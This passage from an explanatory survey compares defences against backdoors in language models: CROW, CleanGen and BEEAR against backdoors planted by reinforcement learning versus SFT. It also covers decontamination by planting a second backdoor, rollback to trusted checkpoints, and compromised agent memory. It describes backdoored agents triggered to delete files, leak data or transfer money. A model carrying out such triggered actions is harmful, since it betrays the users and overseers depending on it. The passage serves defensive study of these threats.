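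The exact reductions are less certain because the rates with a defence come from HarmBench alone, while those without one appear to be averages over three test sets. Counting an attack as successful if any of eight answers is harmful can also hide part of a defence's effect. If every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, CROW's reduction from 68.9% to 61.0% would mean that the chance per answer fell from about 13.6% to 11.1%. For the 200-example SFT backdoor, it would fall from about 17.6% to 3.3%, so the gap between the two kinds of backdoor is still large.

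### Does reinforcement learning plant deeper backdoors?

Guo and colleagues think that reinforcement learning changes how the model decides what to do, while SFT creates shallow associations that a defence can find and erase. Another reason they give is that their trigger gets past the model's usual safeguards by making it write irrelevant text first. This second reason concerns the prompt, and might apply whatever method planted the backdoor.

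Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because only the RLVR backdoor had a long trigger. Self-Reminder weakened the RLVR backdoor about as much as the 200-example SFT backdoor. Only CROW and CleanGen did much better against SFT, and both look for abnormal behaviour caused by a trigger. A trigger made of readable instructions may not cause any. A clean reference model given the same instructions might write similar text, and CleanGen would then flag nothing.

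The long trigger works partly as an ordinary jailbreak prompt, and removing the backdoor would not undo that part of its effect. CROW is weak against ordinary jailbreaks. When Min and colleagues applied it to a clean Llama-2-7B model, the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak prompts fell only from 63% to 42% with $\alpha$ at 5.5, and to 29% with $\alpha$ at 11.

Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning does not always plant deeper backdoors than SFT. After BEEAR, the two RLHF backdoors had a lower attack success rate than four of the five planted by SFT. Liu and colleagues found that harmful reinforcement learning moved a model's token probabilities much less than harmful SFT did, which also fits poorly with the idea that reinforcement learning always plants deeper backdoors.

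The competition models had short triggers and had also gone through SFT on poisoned conversations, so BEEAR might still fail on the RLVR backdoor.

Guo and colleagues' comparison is best read as a warning about CROW and CleanGen, the two defences designed for backdoors. It covers only one attack on one small model. Unlike BEEAR, none of the four defences trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers tested neither an output classifier nor a defence designed for reinforcement learning. Clean preference training, which removed the jailbreak backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted by SFT, would be another obvious defence to test.

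No one seems to have published a replication of the comparison or a removal method built specifically for backdoors planted by GRPO. Ji and colleagues tried a scanner on their own backdoor but did not try to remove it. Their models would suit a better test because they contain a short-trigger backdoor planted by GRPO. Researchers could plant the same trigger in the same starting model by SFT and apply each defence to both versions.

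### Planting a backdoor to remove another

Training a model to forget one backdoor can also remove others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence based on this effect. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B agents. SFT had planted the original backdoors, which made the agents delete files, send data to outsiders or transfer money. In 100 of 115 experiments, the second backdoor took hold. Planting it affected the original backdoor in different ways:

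- In 56 experiments, the original backdoor disappeared.
- In 19, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In eight of these, the trigger usually set off the second backdoor's action instead.
- In 10, the original backdoor partly survived.
- In 15, it still worked.

The next step, training the model to ignore the second trigger, removed most of what remained of the original backdoor. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of the 22 runs that trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 that trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action. These 40 runs included relatively few of the backdoors that had fully survived the first step, so the results may overstate the success rate.

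If a developer plants the second backdoor without going on to the next step, the attacker's trigger may set off the developer's action. That action should therefore be harmless, although the experiments used the same kinds of harmful action for both backdoors.

Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When the researchers planted two to four in the same model, a later defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Even so, training the model to ignore one known trigger reduced the ASR of the others below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Training it to ignore a trigger based on the user's network address helped least, and in one case another backdoor still worked every time.

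The study doesn't show how quickly backdoors fade, because each later training step ran for two epochs and the researchers report no measurements in between. The main results also lack a control model given the same amount of ordinary training without a second backdoor, so some of the 56 erasures might have happened anyway. Survival also depended on which model wrote the poisoned examples. Of five backdoors that survived when one model wrote the examples, four disappeared when another model wrote them.

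A low ASR after this treatment may not mean that every trace of the backdoor is gone. In one model the researchers examined internally, words related to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers even though the agent behaved normally. They did not test whether further training could restore the backdoor.

### Going back to a trusted checkpoint

A developer can also return to a checkpoint from before the poisoning and repeat the later training with clean data. No study described here measured how much time and compute this takes or how often it succeeds. It should take roughly as much as every training stage after the checkpoint, plus the work of finding the poison. For a large model, that could take far longer than the few minutes CROW takes.

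The clean models in these studies are indirect evidence of reliability, because they show what training produces without the poison. Guo and colleagues' clean models, for example, had an attack success rate close to that of the original models. But the researchers knew exactly which prompts to leave out.

Removing only some of the poisoned examples may do little to weaken a backdoor. The SFT backdoor was nearly as strong with 50 poisoned examples as with 200, so removing three-quarters of the 200 would have weakened it only slightly. Discarding all data from a suspect supplier is safer than removing only the examples that look bad.

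The checkpoint must also predate the poisoning, and a clean test result doesn't prove that it does. If the checkpoint already contains a rare planted behaviour like the one Lai and colleagues studied, repeating the reinforcement learning could strengthen that behaviour again.

Replacing the weights may not be enough to clean up a compromised agent. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Matsuoka points out that an agent's stored memory, skills, plugins and configuration files can carry hidden instructions too. The developer also has to rebuild these parts from trusted copies. If the compromised agent could change its own backups, restoring one may bring the hidden instructions back.

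### Repair, filter or discard

The choice depends mainly on what the developer knows and has available.

| Situation | Sensible first choice | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is known and clean data are available | Train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the trigger | Other triggers, or variants of the known one |
| The trigger is unknown but clean safety data are available | BEEAR or latent adversarial training, plus an independent output classifier | No direct way to confirm that the repair worked |
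| A clean model of similar ability is available | Discard the suspect model and use the clean one | The clean model may be less trustworthy than it seems |
| Only a weaker clean model is available | CleanGen, plus an output classifier | CleanGen left an ASR of 57% against the RLVR backdoor |
| An earlier trusted checkpoint and good data records are available | Retrain without anything from the suspect source | Poison from a source nobody suspected |
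| None of these is available | Discard the model | Loss of the model's abilities |

Knowing the trigger makes repair much easier, because the developer can test the result directly. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training against a known trigger always removed that backdoor. The repair should train the model on written refusals, because reinforcement learning can't reward refusals that the model never produces. The developer should then test misspelt and shortened versions of the trigger on requests not used in the repair. Blocking prompts that contain the trigger is a useful stopgap, but a filter for the exact string would miss these variants.

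When the trigger is unknown, the developer can test the repair method on a copy of the model. The developer plants a known backdoor in the copy by the route the attacker probably used, applies the repair, and measures how much of the planted backdoor remains. Success would not prove that the method had removed the real backdoor, but failure would be a good reason not to rely on the method.

Repair makes most sense for a model that would be expensive to replace. If an open model came from an unknown publisher, deleting the files and downloading the original developer's release is usually simpler. A developer that keeps a suspect model in service during the investigation should have an independent classifier check the model's complete outputs, and should remove its access to any tools or data that a backdoor could misuse.
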